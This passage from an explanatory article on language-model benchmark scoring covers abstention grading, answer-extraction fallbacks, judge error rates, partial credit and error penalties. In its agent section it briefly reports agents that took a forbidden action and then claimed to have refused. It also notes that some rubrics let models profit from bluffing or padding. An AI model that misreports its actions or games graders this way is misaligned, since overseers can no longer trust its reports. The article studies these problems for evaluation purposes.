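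The third kind is a language-model judge, which reads the reply alongside the question and the reference answer. It can detect that the reply names two players without choosing either. Its instructions determine how it grades such a reply.

### SimpleQA's three grades

Wei and colleagues' judge marks a reply "correct" if it fully contains the reference answer and contradicts no part of it. The judge marks a reply "incorrect" if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge, and "not attempted" if it neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it.

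By these definitions, the World Cup reply is incorrect. The judge's instructions give a similar example, a reply that offers three possible pairs of names for Barack Obama's daughters, which counts as incorrect even though the first pair is right. A reply that gives only the right answer still counts as correct if it expresses doubt, such as one saying that most people would answer Malia and Sasha but that the model would have to double-check.

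Hedging can change the grade of an incomplete or imprecise answer from incorrect to not attempted. If a question asks for the names of two daughters, "Malia" alone is incorrect, but a reply that names Malia and admits to not knowing the other is not attempted. If the reference answer is 120,000 citations, "100k" is incorrect and "around 100k" is not attempted. The not-attempted grade therefore includes vague answers as well as refusals, so its share of replies is an upper estimate of how often a model openly declined.

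Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA with 1,000 questions, had the judge grade each reply ten times, then read the replies whose grades varied most. One question asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department. The reference answer was 7, and the model replied that the show never gives an exact number. The judge's grades varied on whether that reply counted as an attempt.

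Haas and colleagues rewrote the grading instructions so that a reply with several candidate answers counts as not attempted unless it eventually settles on one. They wanted models to never gain by listing guesses. Accuracy is the same under both versions, but with any penalty for errors, a model that lists guesses scores higher under the newer one.

| Grader | Verdict on the World Cup reply | Points without a penalty | Points with an error penalty of 1 |
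|---|---|---|---|
| Letter search, unreadable replies marked wrong | Wrong | 0 | −1 |
| Letter search, random choice among four options | Right one time in four | 0.25 on average | −0.5 on average |
| Likelihood | Depends on the most probable letter | 0 or 1 | −1 or 1 |
| Judge of Wei and colleagues | Incorrect | 0 | −1 |
| Judge of Haas and colleagues | Not attempted | 0 | 0 |

Researchers keep writing new variants of the grading rules. The judge in *SanSi* (2026) labels a reply "hedged" if it gives several candidate answers and one is right, and such replies earn no credit. The judge in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) ignores hedging words, treats even a random guess as an attempt, and accepts any reply that "covers" the correct answer, so it could mark the World Cup reply correct. *Cortex* (2026) uses SimpleQA's three grades but counts all incomplete answers as incorrect.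 Two papers that report SimpleQA results may therefore define abstention differently.

Scoring also needs a fallback for when a judge returns something other than a grade. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) counts the model's reply as not attempted in these cases. Accuracy is the same as if the reply were marked incorrect, but under a rule that penalizes errors, the model avoids a penalty for the judge's failure.

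### What the code does when it finds no answer

Hasan and Lwowski read the released scoring code of eight benchmarks that ask multiple-choice questions about images. They then ran the code on stored replies from five small open models, so every difference in the results came from the scoring. The last column of the table gives the largest score increase for any model, compared with marking its unreadable replies wrong.

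| Benchmark | Fallback for an unreadable reply | Share of replies affected, by model | Largest gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMAD | Option with the closest spelling | 0–37% | 22.0 |
| OmniMedVQA | Option with the closest spelling | 1–39% | 8.3 |
| PMC-VQA | Option with the closest spelling | 0–61% | 9.7 |
| MMMU | Random option | 4–27% | 8.7 |
| ScienceQA | Random option | 7–84% | 30.3 |
| POPE | "Yes" | 0–5% | 2.5 |
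| MathVista | Closest spelling, after a language model has tried to extract an answer | 1–4% | 1.7 |
| MathVision | Marked wrong | 54–69% | 0 |

MMAD tests whether models can spot defects in industrial parts. The prompt tells models to answer with the option's letter, and when a reply has no letter, the code picks the option closest in spelling. Asked whether a part was defective, one model replied, "The object is a nail." The code matched this to "Yes" and awarded the point. Mistral's Pixtral-12B failed to give a letter on 489 of 1,670 items, once writing "Here's the option's letter from the choices directly." The matching marked about 350 of those 489 replies correct, which raised Pixtral's score from 44.4% to 65.6%. Meta's Llama-3.2-11B rose from 52.2% to 74.1%. The other three models always gave a letter, so their scores didn't change.

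When a grader falls back on a random option because it can't find an answer in the reply, "I don't know" earns a quarter of a point on average on a four-option item, the same as a blind guess. This fallback in effect applies Lindquist's rule for omitted items, and it gives credit for abstention on benchmarks whose documentation doesn't mention any.

Changing only the fallback affected rankings less than scores. In Hasan and Lwowski's tests, the strongest model on each benchmark stayed first, except for one switch on MMMU that was well within chance. Changing how the code searches for an answer had a bigger effect. ScienceQA's code accepts "The answer is B." but not "The answer is (B).", and 460 of Llama's 507 unreadable replies used the second form. Once the code accepted both, Llama's score rose from 44.8% to 74.3%, moving it from last place to fourth. The ScienceQA row therefore mostly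 reflects punctuation, and Hasan and Lwowski leave it out of their headline result.

Marking unreadable replies wrong prevents credit for answers the model never gave, but it also discards some real answers. Human readers labelled 110 of the unreadable MMAD replies without seeing the right answers or any grader's verdict. They found that the model had committed to an option in only 23% of them, while closest-spelling matching had marked 72% correct. But in 17% the model had given the right answer in words, such as "No.", and a rule that requires a letter would score those replies as errors. Under an error penalty, these correct answers would lose points instead of just failing to earn them.

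Closest-spelling matching can also lower a model's score. On PMC-VQA, a set of medical questions, the code applies it to every reply, including those that clearly give an answer letter. It overrode Llama's correct choices on 153 of 600 items and cut the model's accuracy by 19 points overall.

Scoring by likelihood avoids the need to interpret a model's text, but a model's preference for one answer letter can distort the result. On OmniMedVQA, another medical benchmark, Llama gave "A" the highest probability on 459 of 600 items, although "A" was right only 29% of the time. This preference overrode its ability to answer from the images, and its accuracy was 40.3% by likelihood, compared with 56.5% under closest-spelling matching.

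Extracting answers more reliably helps more than choosing a better fallback for unreadable replies. MathVista's code first uses a language model to extract the answer, which cut the false gain from closest-spelling matching from 10 points to 0.9. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) works in a similar way. Its code tries six letter patterns, sends any reply that fits none of them to a judge, and records which method produced each verdict, so readers can separate the answers the judge recovered from the rest. Hasan and Lwowski recommend publishing the share of unreadable replies and the scores under at least two rules.

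Unreadable replies affect scores most for models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, since stronger models usually follow the requested format. Models that reason at length before answering can also be hard to grade, because their reasoning often repeats the list of options. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, one such model, had no unreadable replies on the MMAD benchmark. But eleven of MMAD's thirteen scoring scripts take the last letter in a reply and two take the first, so the model scored either 78.4% or 68.9% depending on the script.

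### Agents that stop without explanation

An agent can abstain by doing nothing, which leaves a grader with no sentence to classify. To study this, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks for *AGENTABSTAIN*. In one task of each pair the agent should act, and in the other a single change, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence, means it should refuse or ask for clarification. The grader combines a program that searches the log for forbidden actions with a language-model judge that decides whether the agent's final message amounts to abstaining.

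Across 17 models, agents both withheld the action and said they were abstaining in 59.9% of the runs where abstaining was correct. In 19.7% they did neither. In 2.6% they took the action and then claimed to have refused, so a judge reading only the final message would have passed them. In the remaining 17.8% they withheld the action but never said so.

Liu and colleagues count silence as failure because, they argue, an agent that stalls without saying anything gives its user nothing to act on. They also rescored the benchmark twice, counting silence first as half a pass and then as a full pass. The rank correlation with the original ordering was 0.958 for half a pass and 0.809 for a full pass, where 1 means an identical order. These rankings use paired accuracy, which requires a model to get both tasks in a pair right.

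One model's rank changes far more than the overall correlation suggests. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was silent in 37.6% of its runs. Counting silence as a full pass raises its success rate on the tasks that call for abstaining from 52.1% to 90.6%, and its rank on that measure from thirteenth to first. Its paired accuracy rises from 33.5% to 57.6% but still ranks only thirteenth, because the model often fails the tasks where it should act.

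Failing silent agents makes sense when a user is waiting for a result. But a user whose agent silently declined to send a wrong payment is better off than one whose agent sent it, and Liu and colleagues rank silence as the least severe of the three failures. Scoring silence as half a pass would reflect that ranking and barely change their results.

### How often graders are wrong

Language-model judges usually give short answers the same grades that people do. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the judge on two. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge with a label for refusals matched a human annotator on 98% to 100% of sampled replies, depending on the type of question.

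*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), a study of whether open models follow a stated threshold, compared two language-model judges with a keyword rule. The rule looks for an abstaining phrase in the first sentence and checks the answer against a list of accepted names. On 240 randomly chosen replies, the judges agreed with human-adjudicated labels 97.1% and 95.4% of the time, and the keyword rule 83.8%. On 60 further replies where the better judge and the keyword rule disagreed, the judge was right on 86.7% and the rule on 10.0%.

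The 13-point difference in agreement was large enough that two of Moon's hypothesis tests came out differently under the keyword rule. For OLMo 3 7B, two versions of the score at an error penalty of 3 differed by 0.309 points per item, and 0.273 of that came from how the grader recognised abstentions.

The direction of a judge's errors matters as much as their number. Kalai and colleagues warn that judges sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics, and that this encourages models to bluff. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, supports this warning. Its three best judges made 60% to 65% of their errors by accepting wrong answers. Other judges are more likely to reject a right answer than to accept a wrong one. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), two judges accepted 2.7% and 7.1% of wrong answers, while the language-model judges tested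 rejected 16% to 20% of right ones. A judge of legal answers in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) accepted about 3% of wrong answers and rejected 15% of right ones, often because the right answers were not specific enough.

On open questions, a judge that accepts even a small share of wrong answers can add more points to a model's score than lucky guesses do. In OpenAI's example of 3,650 unknown birthdays, a model that guesses gets about ten right by chance. If the judge accepted 2.7% of the wrong answers, the model would gain nearly 100 more points. The judge's error rate would be lower for birthdays, because dates are easier to compare than most answers, but on questions with longer answers, guessing may gain more points from the judge's mistakes than from correct answers.

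With an error penalty, both kinds of mistake shift the answer threshold. Let a judge accept a wrong answer with probability f and reject a right one with probability r. An answer that is right with probability p then has a chance of acceptance of p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f. Answering pays when this exceeds t, which means when

p > (t − f)/(1 − r − f).

For the legal judge, f is about 0.03 and r is 0.15, so an intended threshold of 75% becomes 88% in practice. At an intended threshold of 90%, no answer is worth giving, because even one that is certain to be right has only an 85% chance of being accepted. A judge that accepted 7% of wrong answers and never rejected a right one would lower the 75% threshold to 73%. False rejections therefore make a penalised benchmark harsher than its designers intended. False acceptances do the most harm under binary grading, where a wrong guess carries no penalty.

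Some judges also override the answer key. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with false ones and asked judges to grade by the new key. On science questions with randomly swapped answers, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because it rejected replies that matched the false key. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Overriding a faulty key protects a model that gives the true answer, but the same behavior causes errors when the key reflects a fact that changed after the judge was trained.

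## When partly correct answers earn credit

Binary grading gives every wrong answer the same score, however close it came. This loses little information on a question with a two-word answer, but more on a task with a dozen requirements. In one experiment described below, a different rule for incomplete work raised models' scores by 8 to 20 points.

### From exact match to weighted rubrics

The strictest rule is exact match, which gives credit only when a reply agrees with the whole answer key. *INS-ActBench* (Chen, Lin and Xu, 2026) applies it to 1,149 case questions adapted from actuarial examinations. One question lists eight statements about an airline's finances, six of them true. A model that selects five of the true statements and no false ones scores 0.

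All-pass scoring extends this idea to tasks graded by several separate checks. Each SWE-bench problem has tests that fail on the faulty software and should pass after the repair, and usually others that passed before and should still pass. A patch earns 1 if it passes all of them and 0 otherwise, so one that fixes the fault but breaks an unrelated feature earns 0. GDP.pdf applies the same rule to written answers about long documents, with nearly 13 criteria per task on average. Artificial Analysis also runs a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, on which one material hallucination reduces a task's score to 0 even if the work meets every criterion.

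Proportional credit gives a reply the share of parts it got right. IFEval reports both an all-or-nothing score and a proportional one. Its per-prompt score counts a reply only if it follows every instruction in the prompt, while its per-instruction score counts each instruction separately. One prompt asks for a long summary with highlighted sections and no commas. A reply whose only fault is a stray comma fails the prompt but gets credit for two of the three instructions. INS-ActBench uses exact match for case questions but scores spreadsheet tasks by the share of answer cells that are right.

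A weighted rubric lets some parts of an answer count more than others and can subtract points for harmful content. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, uses criteria written by physicians, each worth between −10 and 10 points. A reply's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available. Suppose a rubric offers 10 points for advising emergency care, 6 for asking about other medicines and 4 for plain language, and deducts 8 for recommending an unsafe dose. A reply that advises emergency care and asks about other medicines but also recommends the unsafe dose scores (10 + 6 − 8)/20, or 0.4. A reply that meets no criterion scores 0, while one that only recommends the unsafe dose scores −0.4, so negative points can also give credit for abstaining.

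FrontierCode 2.0 combines a rubric with blocking checks, all of which a code change must pass. Artificial Analysis' description implies that a change that passes them earns a score based on the remaining tests and criteria.

Since 2025, most subjects in Vietnam's national school-leaving examination have included questions with four statements, each of which the candidate must label true or false. The marks for these questions rise faster than the number of correct labels. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scored eight models by the official marks, which appear here beside two other rules.

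| Statements right | Official marks | Proportional credit | All-pass scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Average for coin flips | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

None of these rules discourages guessing. Proportional credit is binary grading applied to each part, since a wrong part scores the same as a missing one. Under the official marks, a candidate who knows three statements and flips a coin for the fourth averages 0.75, compared with 0.50 for leaving it blank. The stricter rules do reduce what someone who knows nothing can score. Guessing every statement by coin flip earns, on average, half the marks under proportional credit and a sixteenth under all-pass scoring.

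### How small error rates add up

Suppose a task has n parts and a model gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others. The model's average score is q under proportional credit and qⁿ under all-pass scoring, which gives credit only if all n parts are right.

| Chance of getting each part right (also the proportional score) | All-pass score, 4 parts | All-pass score, 10 parts | All-pass score, 50 parts |
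|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.06 | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.11 | Under 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

On a ten-part task where errors are independent, a model that halves its error rate per part from 10% to 5% gains 5 points under proportional credit and 25 under all-pass scoring. All-pass scoring therefore spreads out strong models whose proportional scores all lie above 90%, but it barely distinguishes a model that gets half the parts right from one that gets none, which proportional credit places 50 points apart.

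If every GDP.pdf task had the average number of criteria, and a model met each one independently, it would need to meet about 95% of them to pass half the tasks. A 50% pass rate on such a benchmark doesn't, on its own, distinguish a model that gets nearly everything right from one that does half the tasks perfectly and the rest badly.

The same arithmetic applies to repeated attempts. Artificial Analysis scores AA-AnalystAgent, a set of 80 data-analysis tasks, by whether a model succeeds on all five attempts at a task. A model with an independent 90% chance of succeeding on each attempt would score about 59%.

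Real mistakes are rarely independent, however, and when they cluster, qⁿ underestimates a model's chance of completing a task. One of Chen and colleagues' spreadsheet tasks is to calculate the inflation rate in each of 192 months. A model that finds the right formula can copy it down the column, so it will probably get nearly all the cells right or nearly all wrong, and q¹⁹² would be far too low. The effect is milder in the Vietnamese data. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B judged 92.6% of statements correctly. If its errors had been independent, it would have completed about 74% of the four-statement questions, but it completed 81%.

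### Gradual progress that looks sudden

In 2022, researchers described tasks on which small language models scored near zero and models above a certain size did well, and called these "emergent abilities". The sudden jumps worried people who wanted to forecast what larger models would do. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric.

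Schaeffer and colleagues rely on the same arithmetic. A series of ever larger models might get each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. Scored digit by digit, they improve steadily, by smaller steps each time. Scored by exact match, they get about 0%, 11%, 35% and 60%, so an ability seems to appear suddenly between the first model and the third. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 models by how many changes each answer needed to become correct, and the sharp rise became gradual. They also looked at the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, and found that more than 92% appeared under either exact match or a metric that gives a point only if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option.

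Jason Wei, who led the 2022 work on emergence and later SimpleQA, replied that people often care about exact match. Someone who asks for a sum wants the right number. A close answer is still wrong, and any scale for rewarding closeness would be arbitrary. His reply doesn't dispute the arithmetic, but it means that users can experience a sudden change in a model's usefulness even if its underlying skill improved smoothly.

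In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues raised a more direct objection. They compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some benchmarks, including MMLU, models stayed at chance until their prediction error fell below a certain threshold, then improved. The threshold remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with continuous measures based on the probabilities models assigned to the answer options. If that result is right, strict metrics explain only some of the jumps.

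When a benchmark gives credit only if every part of an answer is correct, scores that stay near zero are weak evidence that models aren't improving. A developer who wants early warning of a new capability should also track the share of parts that models get right.

### The same answers under two rules

On the Vietnamese exams, all eight models earned less under the official marks than they would have under proportional credit. The shortfall ranged from 0.020 points per four-statement question for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 0.159 for the weakest model, InternVL3.5-8B. On the 2025 History exam, this loss lowered Qwen3.5-27B from the 90th to the 77th percentile of 481,293 human candidates. The drop was this large partly because the candidates' marks are close together. Near the middle of the distribution, a single step of 0.25 on the ten-point exam moves a candidate several percentile places.

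Only two of the eight models changed places in the ranking. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 got 93.5% of statements right and Qwen3.5-27B 92.6%, but Qwen earned 0.884 points per question and Sonnet 0.881, so they swapped third and fourth place. Sonnet's errors were spread over more questions, and Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a model with its accuracy could have earned anywhere from 0.869 to 0.932 under the official marks.

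They see this sensitivity as a merit because it rewards complete knowledge of a question, but it also rewards luck. One of their baselines gives every question the same four labels without reading it. On the 2026 Biology exam, this baseline and Qwen3.5-27B each got 11 of 16 statements right. Qwen got 3, 2, 3 and 3 right on the four questions, for 1.75 points. The baseline got 2, 4, 1 and 4, for 2.35. With only four such questions per exam, steeply rising marks can put a lucky guesser ahead of a model that came close on every question.

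The choice of rule had a larger effect on INS-ActBench. Chen and colleagues rescored the case questions, giving half a point when a model selected only some of the correct options.

| Model | Exact match | Half credit for incomplete selections | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.3 | 64.3 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.5 | 69.5 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 44.6 | 62.1 | 17.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.9 | 58.1 | 14.2 |
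| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.3 | 57.5 | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 24.8 | 37.7 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.0 | 31.2 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.2 | 40.0 | 19.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16.7 | 30.6 | 13.9 |

When incomplete selections earn half credit, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro goes from 0.8 points behind GPT-5.5 to 5.2 points ahead, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B rises from eighth to sixth. Chen and colleagues infer that models more often miss right options than choose wrong ones, but their figures support this only for some models. If a selection with any wrong option still earned 0, the share of replies that were incomplete selections is twice a model's gain in score. By this calculation, incomplete selections account for 63% of the failures of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus, but only 37% of GPT-5.5's and 26% of Qwen3-14B's.

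The prompt also described a different scoring rule, under which a model would lose the whole point for omitting a correct option. Suppose a model is certain about every option but one, and that one is correct with probability p. Under exact match, including it earns p on average and leaving it out earns 1 − p, so the model should include it if p is above one half. With half credit, leaving it out earns 1 − p/2, because a model that wrongly omits the option still gets half a point, so the model should include it only if p is above two thirds. If the prompt had described half credit, a model able to follow that reasoning would have chosen fewer doubtful options and could have scored higher than it did in the table.

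Another weakness of flat half credit is that choosing two of the six true statements on the airline question earns as much as choosing five. A model could collect many half points by picking only the two options it rates most likely to be true.

A partial grade can be useful even if it doesn't affect the headline score. In *QUARCH*, Prakash, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a judge sort free-text answers about computer architecture into correct, partly correct and incorrect. The official score treats partly correct answers as incorrect. GPT-5.2, released in late 2025, got 74.1% correct and 17.6% partly correct. GPT-4o, from 2024, got 28.5% correct and 40.2% partly correct, so more than half of its failures were partly correct. If partly correct answers earned half credit, GPT-5.2's lead would shrink from about 46 percentage points to 34.

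The value of a partly correct answer can also decide which model ranks first. A version of Qwen3-235B that reasons at length before answering was correct on 57.7% of questions and partly correct on 16.6%. A version without that reasoning was correct on 54.4% and partly correct on 26.5%. The reasoning version leads only if a partly correct answer earns less than a third of a point. Prakash and colleagues give no value above zero for partial correctness, and note that partly correct answers have limited practical use in a field that often needs precise ones.

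In *TRUEBench*, Samsung researchers Park, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to test which rule is better. They wrote checklists for 1,329 workplace requests in 12 languages and used all-pass scoring. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o1, passed 69%. They then rescored the replies under two more lenient rules and measured how closely each rule's ranking of models matched the rankings on other benchmarks.

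| Comparison benchmark | All-pass | Share of criteria met | Share of conversation turns passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.744 | 0.627 | 0.722 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.911 | 0.783 | 0.808 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.931 | 0.918 | 0.927 |

The lower correlations are weaker support for strict scoring than Park and colleagues take them to be. GPQA and MMLU-Pro also use binary grading, and Park and colleagues built TRUEBench because they thought existing benchmarks missed what matters in office work, so closer agreement with those benchmarks isn't clearly a strength. Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' replies, is a better comparison, and the share of criteria met also correlated less well with it than strict scoring did. But scoring by turns affects only the 166 multi-turn conversations, an eighth of the items, and it still cut the correlation with GPQA by a tenth of a point. That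 suggests many models' scores were too close together for their ranks to be stable.

### Credit for effort, length and resemblance

Partial credit makes grading harder. Besides deciding whether an answer is right, as with a short factual answer, the grader must decide how much of an incomplete answer is right and how serious its errors are.

Awarding partial credit in mathematics can be difficult for language models. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four models marked 224 high-school exam answers using a rubric with points for each step. On a sample of 50 answers, two human markers gave exactly the same score 82% of the time. No model matched the expert's score more than 38% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two points on 64 answers. The largest group of these, 26 answers, involved disagreement over how severely to treat an error, and the model often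 gave partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there.

Judges do better on answers from models, which are what benchmarks grade, than on answers from students. When Mao and colleagues had the same judges mark solutions written by language models, Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert's score exactly on 67.6% of them and was off by at least two points on 12.8%. This is still well below the agreement between the two human markers on student work.

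Judges can also give credit for effort. In *Pass or Fail?*, Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis (2026) used Google's Gemma 3 27B to mark answers to open questions from Greek school and university entrance exams on a scale from 0 to 1. It sometimes gave a wrong answer 0.25 for trying, though they don't count how often. If a judge gave every wrong answer 0.25, a model with 20% of its answers right would score 40% and one with 80% right would score 85%, narrowing the gap from 60 points to 45. Such a judge would also encourage guessing more than binary grading does, because even an answer sure to be wrong would earn a quarter of a point.

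Giving credit for resemblance to the reference answer can be worse. BERTScore, an older automatic metric, compares the wording of two texts using a language model's numerical representations of their words. In the Greek study by Kyriazi and colleagues, it gave 0.70 to a completely wrong mathematics answer that the judge scored 0. On the university exams, Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.7% and Gemma 4 26B scored 66.9% by BERTScore, while the judge gave them 30.8% and 74.0%. BERTScore missed almost all of the difference between the models because fluent wrong answers share so much vocabulary with right ones.

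A rubric of separate yes-or-no criteria avoids some of these problems, since the judge never has to choose a fraction. The AA-Briefcase judge is instructed not to give partial credit on any single criterion, although meeting more criteria still raises a model's rating. Park and colleagues tested a similar method on 150 replies. Their checklist verdicts agreed with human pass-or-fail decisions better than ratings on three kinds of numerical scale did, though they describe the agreement as low in absolute terms. The experiment did not compare all-pass scoring with scoring by the share of criteria met.

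Yes-or-no criteria can still reward padding. A longer reply is more likely to mention what the rubric rewards, and irrelevant or false additions don't lower the score unless the rubric has negative points. This is presumably why Artificial Analysis adjusts HealthBench scores for length. To prevent lenient grading, Prakash and colleagues give the judge a "partly correct" label so that it won't mark nearly correct answers as correct, then score that label as 0.

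### How many benchmarks give partial credit

In their audit, Kalai and colleagues counted the benchmarks that give credit for abstaining, not those that give partial credit, but the scoring methods they list allow a rough count of the latter. Of the ten benchmarks, only IFEval, with its per-instruction score, and WildBench, with its ten-point scale, can give a reply partial credit. The other eight use binary grading for each item. Neither this count nor the audit's own result is an estimate for the field as a whole.

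Partial credit is more common in the current Intelligence Index. AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA and FrontierCode 2.0, which together carry 35% of the weight, can all reward incomplete work. All three involve long tasks, where pass-or-fail scoring would discard the most information. The remaining evaluations give credit only for fully correct answers, except for AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate, which doesn't count partly correct answers as wrong.

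### Whether a user can use the part that is right

Park and colleagues defend all-pass scoring by arguing that one missed requirement can make a whole response unusable. This argument is persuasive for a software patch that breaks a working feature, or a translation in the wrong language. It also applies to unsupervised work, where nobody will be there to fix what the model missed. For such tasks, a proportional score of 90% overstates how much a user can rely on the model.

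The argument for all-pass scoring depends on every criterion being essential. All-pass scoring penalizes a missing footnote as much as a wrong total, and adding even trivial criteria makes the test harder. It also magnifies grading errors. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of satisfied criteria, independently of one another, a perfect answer graded on 13 criteria would fail about 12% of the time. Under proportional credit, it would lose 1% of its score on average.

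Partial credit makes more sense when a person will finish the work and can see which parts need attention. It is also better for diagnosing a model's weaknesses. IFEval's per-instruction score can show that a model follows length limits but not formatting instructions, and the QuArch labels distinguish a model that has the right concept from one that gets nothing right. This detail is most useful for weak models because all-pass scoring gives nearly all of them zero.

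The hardest case is an answer that mixes right and wrong parts without marking which is which. If a spreadsheet has 90 correct cells and 10 invented ones, its user may have to check all 100. Proportional credit gives it the same score as a spreadsheet with 90 correct cells and 10 blank ones, which is much easier to repair. All-pass scoring gives both 0. To distinguish them, a rule would have to subtract points for the invented cells, as HealthBench's negative criteria do for harmful advice.

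## Scores that subtract points for wrong answers

Several factual benchmarks now penalize wrong answers, but the penalties vary considerably. A guess with a 30% chance of being right can raise a model's SimpleQA F-score but lower its score on AA-Omniscience. In the Intelligence Index, replacing an abstention with a right answer can even lower a model's score.

### Three measures on one set of replies

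Suppose a model is asked 100 factual questions. It gets 40 right, 10 partly right and 20 wrong, and declines to answer the other 30. Let C, P, W and D stand for those four counts, and N for the total.

Wei and colleagues summarised SimpleQA results with an F-score, the harmonic mean of two percentages: accuracy, and the share of attempted questions that the model got right. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a model can't earn a high F-score by answering only a handful of questions it is sure of. If M is the number of attempts, the formula reduces to

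F = 2C/(N + M).

SimpleQA has no grade for partly correct replies. If its judge marked all ten of these replies as wrong, the model would have 70 attempts and an F-score of 80/170, or 47.1%.

One more attempt raises M by one and raises C by one with probability p, so it raises the F-score on average when p is above F/2. In the example that threshold is about 0.24, equivalent to an error penalty of only 0.31. The threshold can't go above 0.5, because F can't go above 1, and it is zero for a model with no right answers. Even this small penalty can change how models rank. In Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA run, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, 20.6% to 16.0%, but it attempted 97.4% of the items and GPT-5-mini only 36.8%, so GPT-5-mini had the higher F-score, 23.4% to 20.9%. The separate run in OpenAI's blog post shows the same reversal, with F-scores of 29.7% and 24.1%.

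The net score has an error penalty of 1, so its threshold is 0.5 regardless of how the model did on other questions. Anthropic used it in the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes how the company tested the model. If the partly correct replies are marked wrong, the net score in the example is 40 − 30, or 10 points out of 100.

AA-Omniscience uses the same penalty with a finer set of grades. Jackson and colleagues credit Wei and colleagues with the idea of averaging scores with a penalty for errors, and define their Omniscience Index as

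100 × (C − W)/(C + P + W + D).

The example scores 20. Artificial Analysis now calls this figure the net score too, though the stricter version scores partly correct replies differently.

Now suppose the model guesses on the 30 questions it declined, and gets 9 right and 21 wrong.

| Measure | Before guessing | After guessing | Answer threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40 | 49 | 0 |
| F-score | 47.1 | 49.0 | F/2, here about 0.24 |
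| Net score, partly correct marked wrong | 10 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Omniscience Index | 20 | 8 | 0.5 if no reply can be partly correct |

Guesses that were right 30% of the time raised the F-score and lowered the other two penalised measures by 12 points each. A developer tuning a model to SimpleQA's F-score would have reason to make it guess more often than a developer tuning it to AA-Omniscience would.

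### A near miss costs nothing

One AA-Omniscience question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. Jackson and colleagues' grader marks "25" as partly correct, because it is accurate but not detailed enough, and this earns 0, the same as declining to answer. It marks "28.0" as incorrect, which loses a point.

This lowers the confidence a model needs to answer. Answering raises its expected score when the chance of being fully right exceeds the chance of being wrong, and those two chances no longer add up to 1. A model with a 30% chance of giving 24.8, a 50% chance of being close and a 20% chance of being well off gains 0.1 points on average by answering, even though it probably won't be fully right.

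The leniency is reasonable, since "25" misleads a reader far less than "28.0" does, but it makes the score depend more on a difficult judgment. Binary grading gives both replies 0, so the grader doesn't need to distinguish between them, whereas here the distinction is worth a full point. In the example above, ten borderline replies account for the whole gap between a net score of 10 and an Omniscience Index of 20.

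### AA-Omniscience from launch to late 2026

Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields including law, health, business and software engineering. A question-writing agent drew the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or dropped any that were ambiguous or depended on the wording of one document. Models answer from memory, without web search. The prompt instructs them to answer only if they are confident and states that declining is better than giving a wrong answer.

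At launch, all but three of the 36 models in Jackson and colleagues' paper gave more wrong answers than right ones. This shows how rarely those models declined when they didn't know the answer. It doesn't mean they were usually wrong in everyday use, because the designers had tested questions on models from many labs to make sure the final set was hard. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, although GPT-5 and Grok 4 each got more questions right.

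| Model | Date of result | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | ≈22% | 26% | ≈−6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | ≈49% | 81% | ≈−10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | ≈31% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 55% | ≈22% | ≈49% | 33 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | September 2026 | 63% | ≈19% | 51% | 43 |
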